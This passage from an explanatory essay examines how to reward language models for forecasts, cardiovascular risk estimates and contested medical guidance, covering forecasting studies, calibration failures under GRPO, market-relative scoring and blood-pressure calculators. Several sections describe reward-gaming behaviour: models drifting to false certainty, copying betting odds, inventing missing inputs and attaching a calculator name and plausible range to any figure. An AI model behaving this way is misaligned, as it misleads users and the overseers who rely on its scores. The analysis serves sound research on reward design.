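| 230 Forecast-Dojo events (AlphaBet) | 0.731 | 0.626 | Equal chances: 0.771 |
| 343 FutureX events (AlphaBet) | 0.612 | 0.528 | Equal chances: 0.680 |

The 0.190 in the first row comes from combining seven forecasts per question. It is better than the 0.202 scored by OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. Calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

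*Future-as-Label* reports a 27% better Brier score and a drop in calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104 on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On questions the team generated, the Brier score improved by 19%. The untrained model was barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. All of the authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software generated the team's questions.

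Ye and colleagues tested where AlphaBet's improvement came from. They collected the articles the model found before and after training, then gave both sets to the same readers, including two models they hadn't trained. Every reader forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model also beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read identical articles, and by 0.035 when neither had anything to read. Training improved the search a little, but most of the gain came from turning the same evidence into better probabilities. Part of that larger gain looks like a general correction of poor calibration that needs no evidence.

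Training on several dates per event also improved the score on the Forecast-Dojo events, from 0.668 for a version trained on one date per event to 0.626 for the full version. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts more than two weeks ahead but only 0.017 in the last three days, when the news has usually made the answer fairly clear.

Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days and found that accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. All the test questions for this comparison came from a single day, so the improvement could partly reflect what happened on that day.

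### Why forecasts drift to 0% and 100%

One of Turtel and colleagues' models learned false certainty even though a proper score should discourage it. Of its forecasts, 39.3% were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, it called the chance "extremely low, almost zero" and answered 0.000. Extreme forecasts aren't always mistakes, since many events are nearly certain, but a probability of exactly zero means the event is impossible.

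The cause was an ordinary training setting in GRPO, a common method for training language models with rewards. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The division keeps the updates at a similar size across questions, but it also erases the difference between a small mistake and a large one.

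Suppose a model gives two forecasts, 60% and 90%, for an event whose true chance is 60%. If the event happens, their Brier rewards are −0.16 and −0.01, which puts the 90% forecast 0.075 above the average of the two. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.81, which puts the 90% forecast 0.225 below the average. Its expected advantage is 0.6 × 0.075 − 0.4 × 0.225 = −0.045, so training discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two rewards makes both gaps exactly 1, which turns the Brier score into a right-or-wrong reward. The 90% forecast then gains 1 in 60% of cases and loses 1 in 40%, an average of +0.2, so training makes it more likely.

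Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this also happens with larger groups. They first used a toy model and 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability. With the division, the model learned to give the lowest possible probability for every category below 50% and the highest for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from laboratory experiments to predict whether switching off one gene would strongly affect others. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

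Accuracy barely changed in either experiment. The gene model was right 67% of the time with the division and 68% without it, so a designer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in questions with several possible answers. They also showed mathematically that the division doesn't always cause overconfidence and can instead flatten the probabilities or move them from one answer to another.

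Turtel and colleagues fixed the drift by removing the division, which left only 7.9% of forecasts in the outer tenths. But training became less stable, and some answers mixed Chinese with English or contained gibberish. The team then added penalties for those faults and trained on the larger question set, which produced fewer garbled answers and put 13.1% of forecasts in the outer tenths.

Training on the same question repeatedly can also push a model's forecasts to the extremes. The outcome is the same each time, so if the event happened, the best forecast for that question moves toward 100%, whatever the odds were beforehand. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in date order, because on later passes the model "learns the future". Lee, Yang and colleagues worry in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that a model giving extreme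 forecasts has probably stopped searching and reasoning properly, the skills the training is meant to develop.

### How little one outcome shows

The reward covers the whole answer, including its reasoning. Suppose one answer weighs the evidence carefully and says 60%, while another relies on a rumor and says 95%. If the event happens, the first loses 0.16 and the second only 0.0025, so training reinforces the rumor and the habit of trusting rumors. If it doesn't happen, the first loses 0.36 and the second 0.90. Over many events the careful approach scores better, but only if training includes enough similar events for some of them not to happen. Lee and colleagues point out that many important events are rare. The United States elects a president only every four years, and no two campaigns are alike.

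Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, tested how well outcomes reveal bad reasoning. They checked 150 attempts by advanced models at 30 live Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence, faulty logic and unsupported changes in probability. The models predicted the right outcome about as often in attempts with errors as in attempts without them. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a modest difference, but a reward based on these outcomes would have given high scores to much of the faulty reasoning.

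Their alternative is a rubric that a model judge applies without knowing the outcome. It covers the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence, the reasoning, the probabilities, and the accuracy of the notes that the model carries forward. An ordinary stretch of work scores between 0 and 1. Fabricated facts, impossible probabilities and the use of leaked outcomes score −1. The designer could use this reward on the shares claim without waiting until 2027.

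Training with the rubric also depends on the judge's idea of good forecasting. The results don't show that it works better than training on outcomes, because the main comparison doesn't include the same model trained that way. On 126 Polymarket questions, the untrained model scored 0.221. Letting it condense its notes as it worked lowered the score to 0.193, and training it to imitate examples lowered it to 0.162. Training with the rubric then gave 0.147 with one algorithm and 0.160 with another. The human reference scored 0.134.

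The noise in outcomes also makes it hard to tell a good forecaster from a poor one. Suppose each event in a set has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 50%. When an event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.09, and when it doesn't, the second's is better by 0.11. The first forecaster's average advantage is therefore 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.098 on any one question, nearly ten times as large.

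It takes about 384 questions, or (2 × 0.098 / 0.01)², for the expected advantage to be twice its standard error, a common standard for a clear difference. After ten questions, the forecaster who says 50% is ahead 37% of the time. That falls to about 13% after 100 questions and about 2% after 400. Even with 400 questions, the measured difference meets the standard only about half the time, and meeting it four times in five would take around 750.

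Larger errors can be detected with far fewer questions. About 43 are enough to distinguish a forecaster who says 90% from one who says 60%. Training on outcomes therefore corrects gross overconfidence well but improves finer judgment slowly. This fits the results so far, where much of the improvement has been in calibration.

These numbers apply only if the questions are independent. AlphaBet's 3,965 tasks contain only 1,028 outcomes, and the answers to many questions about the same week's news share a cause. Asking whether each S&P 500 company's stock will rise next month gives 500 questions, but a market crash would make the answer to most of them no.

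### Markets

Forecasts about share prices are harder still, because other people have already traded on the public evidence. If good news about a company made everyone expect its shares to be worth more next week, they would buy now and the price would rise today. A model given the news therefore gets mostly information that the price already reflects. To be useful, its forecast has to use something that other buyers have missed or misjudged.

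A model can look good at forecasting share prices even if it can't tell a good year from a bad one. Investors expect some return for the risk of holding shares, and broad US indexes have risen in most years. Suppose they rise in 70% of years. A model that answers "up" every year is then right 70% of the time. If it instead gives a 70% chance of a rise every year, its average Brier score is 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. It can get this score by learning only the base rate.

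A short training period can make this worse. The events have to be newer than the model, so they often cover only a year or two, and Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on a boom may do badly in a downturn. If prices rose throughout the training period, the model earns the highest reward by always forecasting a 100% chance of a rise, and its forecasts will be badly wrong in the first year that prices fall.

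A fairer measure compares the forecast with a reference that anyone could have used. For a question on Polymarket, this is the market price at the moment of the forecast, since a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and costs 60 cents implies a chance of roughly 60%. If *m* is that price, the relative score is:

(*m* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²

A forecast that copies the market price earns a reward of exactly zero. If the true chance is 60% and the price is 50 cents, a forecast of 60% earns 0.01 on average. A share index has no such price because its level isn't a probability, so the base rate is the obvious reference for forecasts about an index.

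Relative scoring measures forecasting skill but does little to improve it during training. All the forecasts in a training group concern the same question, so they share the same *m* and *y*, and the first term cancels when the program subtracts the group's average. The model therefore gets the same updates as under the plain Brier score. In a boom, training would still favor the most bullish answer in every group. The remedy is to train on questions from falling markets as well.

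Measured this way, language models haven't beaten the markets. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, the best model's Brier score was 0.039 worse than the Polymarket price. On questions from August 31 to September 5, 2026, Chai and colleagues' best model was only 0.012 worse than the human reference. The studies used different questions, so the narrower gap doesn't prove that models have improved. Ye and colleagues compared log scores instead. On a geometric average, AlphaBet gave the eventual outcome about 67% as much probability as the crowd did, up from 48% before training.

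Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets on their 1,265 questions. For each question, the simulation bought one share in "yes" if the model's probability was above the market price and bet against "yes" if it was below, paying one cent extra for fees. Their best combined model made $52 on $433 of bets, a 12% return, and o1 made $39.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit, because a bet makes money if the model is on the right side of the price, even if its probability is far off. Nearly all of the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was confident, the bets did no better than chance. Every model in the simulation made money, including the untrained one, even when the program forced it to bet on every question, so out-of-date prices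 in thinly traded markets are a plausible explanation. The simulation also assumes that someone would have sold at the last quoted price plus a cent, but a real buyer might have found no seller.

Leaks do more damage in tests against a market than in other tests, because real advantages over a market are so small. Suppose the prices are all near 50 cents and the answers to 2% of the questions have leaked to a model. Its average Brier score improves by 0.005, about the same as if it had beaten the price by 7 percentage points on every question without leaks. Backtests, which replay past dates as if they were the present, are especially prone to leaks. A model trained on text from 2025 can still use the fact that share prices fell in 2022, even if it is told that the date is January 2022.

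Models can also use the market's own forecast. Han and colleagues let their models search the web freely and acknowledge that the models may find betting odds. A model that looks up the odds and repeats them would get good Brier scores and a relative score of about zero. Some designers deliberately train on prices, because a price of 60 cents is a steadier target than a yes or no. Lee and colleagues note that a model trained only on prices will have trouble beating them, and recommend combining prices with outcomes. They describe an earlier method that accepts any forecast within 15 points of the price, in the direction of the outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, forecasts from 60% to 75% count as correct. If the range includes its endpoints, a model that repeats the price is always marked correct, so the method still favors copying the price.

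Most of this evidence concerns events that settle within days or weeks, so it offers little basis for judging forecasts of a share index a year ahead. In their survey, Xu and colleagues conclude that current evidence doesn't establish that language models extend a series of numbers, such as prices, better than specialized forecasting programs do. They cite one experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. They also separate forecasting skill from profitable decisions, a distinction that had emerged in M6, a forecasting competition on financial assets.

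Yearly forecasts of a single index would also take too long to test. If the true chance of a rise differed from the base rate by 10 points each year, a perfect forecaster would need nearly 400 years to clearly outperform someone who always gave the base rate.

### The shares claim, scored three ways

Suppose the true chance that the S&P 500 will be higher in October 2027 equals the base rate of 70%. The table shows the average reward for claiming that a rise has a 70% chance and for claiming that a rise is certain.

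| Treatment | "70% chance of a rise" | "Certain to rise" |
|---|---|---|
| Fact, marked right or wrong after a year | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Opinion, left out of the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Probability, minus the Brier score | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Probability, compared with the base rate | 0 | −0.09 |

The first row assumes the designer waits a year to check the claim, because a verifier checking it today would find only other people's forecasts. If the designer treats the claim as an opinion, as the fact-checking schemes that discard predictions do, the reward ignores both versions.

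Only the last two treatments distinguish honest doubt from false certainty, and both need a numerical forecast. Many people would rather read "probably" than "70%", so a designer might train the model on percentages and let it use words with the public. But that training wouldn't reward consistency between the words and the percentages, so a model that is well calibrated in training could still write "probably" for both 55% and 95%. The designer would have to score the words too, for example by having a separate reader turn each phrase back into a number before the program calculates the Brier score.

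The honest forecast can still be useful to the person who asked about their savings, even though its relative score is zero. They may not have known the base rate, and a 30% chance of a loss within a year matters if they need the money for a house deposit next autumn. But the yes/no question leaves out how far prices might fall, and a model trained only on such questions gets no practice at estimating that.

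## Risk estimates with wide uncertainty

The reply about a blood pressure of 134/84 also claimed, "Your ten-year risk is about 8%." Like the shares claim, this gives the chance of an event, but it comes from a published formula, so a program can check the figure as soon as the chatbot writes it. But several published formulas exist, and they often disagree about the same person. Nobody can observe the person's true risk to find out which formula came closest.

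### What the 8% describes

An 8% result from a risk calculator is a rate for a group of people. The American Heart Association suggests that doctors explain it as "X out of 100 people like you". Statisticians call those people the reference group, and each calculator defines it differently.

The 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations define the group by age, sex, race, systolic pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, smoking and use of blood pressure drugs. The American Heart Association's 2023 calculator, PREVENT, leaves out race and adds kidney function and use of cholesterol drugs. The older equations cover heart attacks and strokes, while the PREVENT figure that doctors use for blood pressure decisions also includes heart failure. A claim of 8% is therefore incomplete without the name of the calculator, as the threshold claim was without a date.

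### Where the spread comes from

The choice of calculator can change the risk estimate a great deal. Paul Muntner's team compared the older equations with PREVENT on US adults with stage 1 hypertension and found average ten-year risks of 5.4% and 2.9%, according to HealthDay's *PREVENT Equations Show Lower ASCVD Risk Than Pooled Cohort Equations* (2024). *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* reports a similar gap, 7.5% against 3.6%, among 50,123 patients at US primary care clinics. Both comparisons left out heart failure, so the gap isn't explained by the calculators covering different illnesses.

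*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* lists five versions of PREVENT: a base version, three that each add one measure (a urine test, a blood sugar test or neighborhood deprivation), and a full version with all three. When Metlock and colleagues ran several versions on the same national survey, the average risk was 8.5% with the base version and 12.5% with their fullest one. That gap is suspicious because extra information should move individual estimates up or down, but the average should barely change if both versions are accurate for the population. Either one version fits this population badly or something went wrong in the calculation. Sayed, Peterson and Navar (2026), in *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines*, used an overlapping set of survey years and found that the base and expanded versions made similar numbers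 of people eligible for drugs.

Sampling error is a separate source of spread, because every calculator is based on data from a limited number of people. If a group's true risk is 8%, a sample of 100 people will usually contain between 3 and 13 who fall ill, and a sample of 1,000 between 63 and 97. This hardly matters for a typical American using PREVENT, because the American Heart Association used data from over 6.5 million adults, and HealthDay reports 211,515 cases of cardiovascular disease among them. It matters more for people with unusual combinations of details, since few others in the data share them.

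A large sample also doesn't help if the formula leaves out an important predictor. In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and Sang (2024) checked predictions for people with high levels of the protein albumin in their urine, a sign of kidney damage. The base version scored 1.39 for these people on a calibration measure where 1 means that predictions match outcomes perfectly. Adding the urine test brought the score to 1.05.

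The third source of spread is the differences between people within a group. In a group with an 8% risk, everyone could have an 8% chance, or half could have 2% and half 14%. The calculator gives all of them the same figure, which would be correct for the group in both cases. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied only the urine test result of a hypothetical 50-year-old woman who was average in every other respect, and her risk ranged from 0.9% to 4.0%. Without the test, PREVENT would give all these women the same estimate, and collecting the same data on more patients wouldn't separate them.

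A range such as "4% to 8%" could mean that calculators disagree, that the data are limited, or that people in the group differ. Each calls for a different response. For example, a blood or urine test might help with differences between people, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide which calculator to trust.

### A new calculator and a lower threshold

The 2025 US guideline replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT and lowered the treatment threshold from 10% to 7.5%. The lower threshold mostly offsets PREVENT's lower estimates, so it expands treatment less than it might appear to. Radcliffe Cardiology's *New BP Guideline Adopts PREVENT Risk Assessment* describes the new threshold as roughly equivalent to the old one, and Kanbay and colleagues equate it with 15% on the Framingham Risk Score, an older calculator. The same level of risk can therefore be reported as 7.5%, 10% or 15%, depending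 on the calculator.

Equivalence was one reason for choosing 7.5%. The American Heart Association also cites the entry criteria of treatment trials and evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. But the thresholds are equivalent only on average, and some people fall above one and below the other.

Metlock and colleagues identified the groups that did so, and the groups' averages can serve as two example patients. A man of 55 with a blood pressure of 132/82 has a risk of 11.6% on the older equations and 6.5% on PREVENT. A woman of 64 with a blood pressure of 133/76 has a risk of 7.3% on the older equations and 8.7% on PREVENT. Her estimate probably rises because PREVENT counts heart failure and accounts for her weaker kidney function.

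| Calculator and threshold | Man of 55 | Woman of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations, 10% (2017 rule) | Tablets now | Lifestyle changes |
| PREVENT, 7.5% (2025 rule) | Lifestyle changes first | Tablets now |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, 7.5% (mixed up) | Tablets now | Lifestyle changes first |
| PREVENT, 10% (mixed up) | Lifestyle changes first | Lifestyle changes first |

The last two rows don't match any guideline, but a language model could easily produce them by applying only half of the change. Pairing PREVENT with the old threshold would keep both patients off tablets for now. "Lifestyle changes first" means tablets follow after a few months if the changes haven't worked.

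The threshold matters even with the same calculator. Krishnan and colleagues calculated the ages at which an otherwise average person reaches 7.5% and 10% risk on PREVENT. Women reach these thresholds at 68 and 72, and men at 63 and 67, so mixing them up could delay tablets by about four years.

Few patients are in this position. *2025 Hypertension Guideline Update Modestly Expands Stage 1 Treatment Eligibility* (Bartelt, Sahakian and colleagues, 2026) applied both rules to 1.7 million US patients with stage 1 hypertension. The share eligible for drugs rose from 45.2% to 47.0%, and the advice changed for 3.2%. Sayed and colleagues found that the share of untreated adults who should start drugs at once barely changed, from 18.7% under the old rule to 18.4% under the new one. Another 10.8% would become candidates if lifestyle changes failed, a much larger effect than that of the new calculator.

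An earlier version of the 1.7-million-patient study, *2025 Hypertension Guideline Update Expands Stage 1 Treatment Eligibility* (March 2026), gave a very different estimate, putting the rise at 57% to 73%. It took the old scores from patients' records and calculated the new ones, whereas the July version calculated both from the same laboratory values. The July version doesn't explain the revision and covers a slightly different age range, but the change in method probably explains much of the difference. A reward designer who took answer keys from medical records could have the same problem, since a stored score may be based on older measurements than the ones the model sees.

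Outcome data haven't shown which calculator gives better advice to people whom the two classify differently. Grobman, Wang and Ngige (2026), in *Hypertension treatment and risk of cardiovascular disease or mortality across risk equations*, reanalyzed data from 1,794 participants in SPRINT, a trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. Of these, 6.6% were at high risk only by PREVENT and 5.0% only by the older equations. Intensive treatment roughly halved the rate of heart disease and cardiovascular death among people at high risk by both, but the other groups had too few events to show an effect. Reward designers have no agreed risk estimate to treat as correct for patients the calculators classify differently.

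### Matching a calculator's output

The most direct reward scores a model on whether it reproduces a calculator's result. Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built such a training program in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*. It picks one of several hundred medical formulas or scoring scales, draws random input values, turns them into a short patient description and computes the answer. The model gets 1 if its final number matches and 0 if it doesn't. For formulas, the program accepts a difference of up to 1% to allow for rounding during the calculation. MedCalc-Bench, an earlier test with 55 calculators and 1,047 cases, sets its tolerance by type of task.

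A tolerance that suits a drug dose may be too narrow for a risk estimate. If the PREVENT calculator returns 8.3% and the tolerance is 1% of that value, the model's answer must fall between 8.22% and 8.38%, so "8.3%" gets full marks and "about 8%" gets none. This reward would teach the model to quote decimals, which is false precision when another respectable calculator might differ by several percentage points.

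If the tolerance is instead one percentage point, "about 8%" passes, but so does 7.4%, which is on the other side of the treatment threshold. The strict version can also let such an error through. If the calculator returns 7.45% and the model gives 7.51%, the answer is within 1% but the advice is wrong. The strict version would also reject 20% when the calculator returns 18%, although that error doesn't change the treatment advice.

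A designer could avoid most of this by having the model give the exact output to the marking program and a rounded figure to the user. The program would check both numbers and confirm that rounding hadn't moved the figure across the threshold.

The reward also depends on which calculator supplied the answer key. For the man of 55, one calculator gives 11.6% and another gives 6.5%, so a model that answers with one figure fails if the key uses the other. The question has to name the calculator, or the key has to allow either figure when the answer names the calculator it came from.

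The PREVENT calculator returns no estimate if a required input such as kidney function is missing. Few people who ask a chatbot about their blood pressure will know their kidney function, so the correct reply is often to ask for it. But the training cases of Mao and colleagues include all the inputs, and their reward gives 0 for both a refusal and a wrong guess, so a model loses no reward by inventing a missing value rather than refusing.

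Most of the models that Mao and colleagues tested in 2025 got fewer than 30% of the answers right, and the best untrained one got 31.1% on their own test. Arithmetic should matter less over time, though, because a model that can run code doesn't have to do the sums itself, and the American Heart Association makes the code for PREVENT available. Models still have to learn to choose the right calculator and check that the inputs are complete, and a reward for the final number tests these skills only indirectly.

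### Waiting for the outcome

A designer could ignore the calculators and score each estimate against whether the person falls ill, using the Brier score as for any forecast. But the outcome takes ten years to arrive, and a single outcome is as noisy as it is for other forecasts. If a person's true risk is 8%, an estimate of 1% gets the better score 92 times out of 100, because that is how often such people stay well. The true figure scores better only on average, over many patients. If the true risk is 6.5%, an estimate of 8% is far enough off to change the advice, but a designer would need around 4,300 patients for the average gap in scores to reach twice its standard error.

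Advice can also change the outcome used to score it. Someone told that their risk of a heart attack is 8% may start taking tablets, and if they then avoid a heart attack, the reward counts this as evidence that 8% was too high. Share price forecasts don't usually have this problem, because what a chatbot tells one saver doesn't usually affect the price.

The designer could avoid the wait by using records of patients from 2014 or earlier, showing the model only what doctors knew then, and scoring it on what happened. But the model would learn the risks of that period. The American Heart Association cites changes in cardiovascular risk since the Pooled Cohort Equations were developed as a reason for replacing them, so a model trained this way might be well calibrated for patients from ten years ago and wrong for patients today.

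### Scoring a range against a group

Noise is much smaller if the designer compares the claim with a whole group, and the model can then state a range instead of a single figure. The interval score is the standard way to mark a range. Let the model state a lower end *l* and an upper end *u*, and let *x* be the rate that researchers later observe in the group. For a 90% range, which should contain the observed rate nine times in ten, the score is:

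- (*u* − *l*), if *x* is inside the range
- (*u* − *l*) + 20 × (*l* − *x*), if *x* is below it
- (*u* − *l*) + 20 × (*x* − *u*), if *x* is above it

As with the Brier score, lower is better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the share of cases that the range may miss, here 2/0.1 = 20. The table gives the scores when the observed rate is 6%.

| Stated range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
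| 5.5% to 6.5% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% to 8% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6.5% to 7.5% | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0% to 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 8% to 10% | 2 | 40 | 42 |

The range of 8% to 10% is narrow and sounds well informed, but it scores no better than 0% to 42%. Rewarding the model just for giving a range that contains the rate would be a bad design, since "0% to 100%" would always earn the reward.

Like the Brier score, the interval score rewards honest estimates. Raising the upper end by one point adds 1 to the penalty but removes 20 if the rate turns out to be higher still, so it is worth doing only while the chance of that is above 1 in 20. The same applies at the lower end. The model therefore does best by leaving a 5% chance that the rate is above the interval and a 5% chance that it is below.

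An honest range can still be too wide to act on. Suppose a model knows little about the person and thinks the group's rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 2% to 14%. Its best range is 2.6% to 13.4%, with an average score of 11.4. If it stated 6% to 8% to sound helpful, its average score would be 45.3. The reward correctly scores the wide range better, but that range covers both people who should start tablets now and people who should wait. Lowering the level to 50% wouldn't help, because the best range would then be 5% to 11%, which still includes the 7.5% threshold. Only more information would properly narrow the range, so the designer also has to let the model ask questions or run a calculator.

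The observed rate is also noisy. In a group of 200 people with a true risk of 6%, chance alone would put the observed rate below 4% or above 8% nearly one time in five. A model trained on groups of this size would learn to widen its ranges to cover the noise in the test data. Larger groups reduce the noise, but they also include people who are less alike.

Treatment can also change the rate. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compared both calculators' predictions with ten-year outcomes in a US population. The Pooled Cohort Equations predicted too many heart attacks and strokes overall. Among people who didn't take statins, the main cholesterol drugs, the equations were close for most levels of risk, and PREVENT predicted too few. Whether 8% is too high or too low depends partly on whether it means the risk without treatment or the risk among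 people who often get treated. Someone deciding whether to take a statin mostly wants to know the risk without treatment, but a rate taken from ordinary medical records is closer to the risk among people who often get treated.

Even a range that scores perfectly describes only the group's risk. If the model said "4% to 8%" and researchers observed 6%, the range scores well, but some people in that group may have had a 1% risk and others 20%. Nothing in the interval score discourages the model from wording the range so that readers mistake it for the limits of their own risk.

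### Credit for naming the calculator and the range

Most designers don't have observed rates for every kind of patient, so a rubric is easier. It might give two points for naming the calculator and one for stating a range. Here is an answer that would earn all three:

"PREVENT puts your ten-year risk at 8% (range 6% to 10%), which is below the 10% at which US guidance advises drugs."

The advice is wrong, because the 10% belongs to the older calculator and 8% on PREVENT is above the threshold. The range is also doubtful, since PREVENT returns one figure for each outcome and the model must have found the 6% and 10% somewhere else or made them up. A rubric of this kind rewards citation without understanding and would teach a model to attach "PREVENT" and a plausible margin to any number it produces.

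Saying that a risk estimate comes from PREVENT may not be enough to identify it. In 2026 US cholesterol guidance also moved to PREVENT, but to an estimate that leaves out heart failure. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* sets its thresholds at 3%, 5% and 10%. The same person now has one PREVENT risk for blood pressure and a different one for cholesterol, each with its own thresholds. A judge that relied on the American Heart Association's PREVENT FAQ could also go wrong, because the advice there is still to use the Pooled Cohort Equations for decisions about statins.

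A program can check much of this if the model has to state its inputs. It would rerun the named version of the calculator, compare the result with the figure in the answer, and look up that version's threshold. The answer would earn the three points only if all of these agreed. The program would reject the answer quoted above at the last step, even though that answer contained every item on the simpler rubric.

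The range would need its own rule, which could give credit only if the answer explains where the range comes from, for example by giving two calculators' results or saying how much a missing urine test could change the figure. The rubric could also give a point for saying that the risk is close to the threshold. The American Heart Association advises doctors to weigh individual circumstances and the patient's preferences especially near 7.5%, so knowing this is probably more useful to somebody at 8% than a more precise figure.

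## Recommendations on which experts disagree

Even if a model chooses the right calculator, runs it correctly and reports a risk of 8%, the person with the 134/84 blood pressure reading still won't know whether to take tablets. Committees that have read many of the same trials give different advice for this patient. A reward therefore has to score the claim "You should start tablets now" without an agreed answer.

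### Current advice for 134/84

The table shows when three major guidelines recommend drugs, based on the comparison in *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape*. SCORE2 is the European counterpart of PREVENT.

| Guideline | Drugs whatever the person's risk | Drugs at 130–139/80–89 |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2025 | From 140/90 | With cardiovascular disease, diabetes, kidney disease or a PREVENT risk of 7.5% or more; for others, if three to six months of lifestyle changes fail |
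| European Society of Cardiology, 2024 | From 140/90 | After three months of lifestyle changes, with cardiovascular disease, organ damage, diabetes, kidney disease, inherited high cholesterol or a SCORE2 risk above 10% |
| European Society of Hypertension, 2023 | From 140/90 up to age 79, and from a systolic 160 after that | With cardiovascular disease, mainly coronary |

England's rules come from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). *Diagnosis and management of hypertension in adults* (Jones, McCormack and colleagues, 2020) reports that NICE kept 140/90 as the threshold for diagnosis in its 2019 guideline. In February 2026, according to its *Update information*, NICE added a recommendation to offer healthy-living advice to people with raised blood pressure but no diagnosis of hypertension.

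Suppose the person's risk is 8% on PREVENT and below 10% on SCORE2. The guideline used in Boston advises tablets now, while those used in Milan and Manchester advise changes in diet and exercise. European guidelines can also disagree with each other. With a SCORE2 risk of 12% and no other illness, the same person would qualify for tablets after three months under the cardiologists' guideline but not under the hypertension society's.

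### Why the committees differ

Committees don't all read the same evidence or trust it equally. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models help experts write guidelines, and compares its work with NICE's working papers on 12 eye-care questions. With a senior specialist checking the output, the system kept 88.85% of the studies that NICE had included, and its ratings of how certain the evidence was matched NICE's 86.06% of the time. Without human help, the figures fell to 79.80% and 68.78%. The assisted system still reached the same recommendation as NICE in 91.67% of cases, so different readings of the evidence often lead to the same advice. Lin and colleagues have experts frame the question, judge the quality of evidence and write the final recommendation, because they regard these steps as matters of interpretation and values.

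Recommendations also differ by medical specialty. Hematialam, Garbayo and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Conceptual Distances between Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*, studied seven guidelines issued between 2010 and 2016, six of them from US organizations. For women aged 50 to 74, the radiologists recommended a mammogram every year and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended one every two years. Both groups are American, so region can't explain the difference. The researchers compared the vocabulary of the full documents with an expert's map of where the advice differed, and found roughly 70% similarity. They conclude that each society brings different knowledge to the question. But the differences in vocabulary could reflect either what a society knows or what it cares about, since radiologists would write more about imaging in both cases.

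Experts sometimes disagree about how much weight to give harms. Kanbay and colleagues note that the US guideline encourages people to get their systolic pressure below 120, while the European Society of Hypertension recommends against actively aiming that low. According to *The "Lower Is Better" Debate in Hypertension Management*, the European cardiologists accept targets as lenient as 140/90 for people who are frail, over 85 or dizzy when they stand, whereas the US guideline sets a target below 130/80 for nearly everyone.

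Money and local conditions also contribute to disagreement between guidelines. According to *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, the European societies began issuing their own guidelines in 2003 to suit an older population with wide access to health care. Metlock and colleagues expect many of the US patients who newly qualify for drugs, particularly older women with metabolic problems, to get only lifestyle advice under the European rules. They attribute such differences to each health system's philosophy, since the patients' underlying risk is the same. Timing also causes differences, because a committee that finished in 2023 couldn't use trials or calculators that came out later.

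### Which part is evidence and which is value

As an invented example, suppose tablets cut everyone's ten-year risk of an illness by a quarter, and 10 in 100 people who take them get side effects that bother them. For people with an 8% risk, treating 100 would prevent two illnesses and cause ten cases of side effects. Treatment is worthwhile if preventing one illness matters more than avoiding five cases of side effects.

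If *R* is the person's risk and *V* is how many times worse the illness is than the side effects, treatment is worthwhile when:

0.25 × *R* × *V* > 0.10

A committee that sets *V* at 4 will recommend treatment from a risk of 10%, and one that sets it at about 5.3 will recommend it from 7.5%. They could agree about every trial and still publish different thresholds. Better trials would correct the 0.25 and the 0.10, but no trial can measure *V*. The real US and European thresholds also differ because they come from different calculators.

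Even an argument that looks purely factual can contain a value judgment. A critic of the 2019 NICE guideline, whose comments appear on the medical news site Medical Brief, compares a patient with a systolic pressure of 138 and a risk of 20% with one who has a pressure of 142 and a risk of 10%. NICE recommends treatment only for the second patient, although the first would gain about twice as much. With the invented figures above, tablets would prevent five illnesses per 100 people like the first patient and 2.5 per 100 like the second. The critic calls this illogical, and it is if preventing illness is the only aim. A committee might still accept it to have a single cut-off that every clinic can apply.

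In *Hypertension in adults*, NICE leaves part of the treatment decision to the patient by telling clinicians to discuss the patient's risk and preferences, "including no treatment". A reward can therefore score the claim "tablets would prevent about two illnesses per 100 people like you" against evidence, but the advice "so you should take them" also depends on the user's own *V*.

### One guideline as the answer key

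The simplest design picks one guideline and grades every answer against it. This makes the grading consistent, but it teaches the model that the committee behind that guideline is right. A model trained on the US guideline would lose reward for advising a patient in Milan to wait, even though that is the standard advice there.

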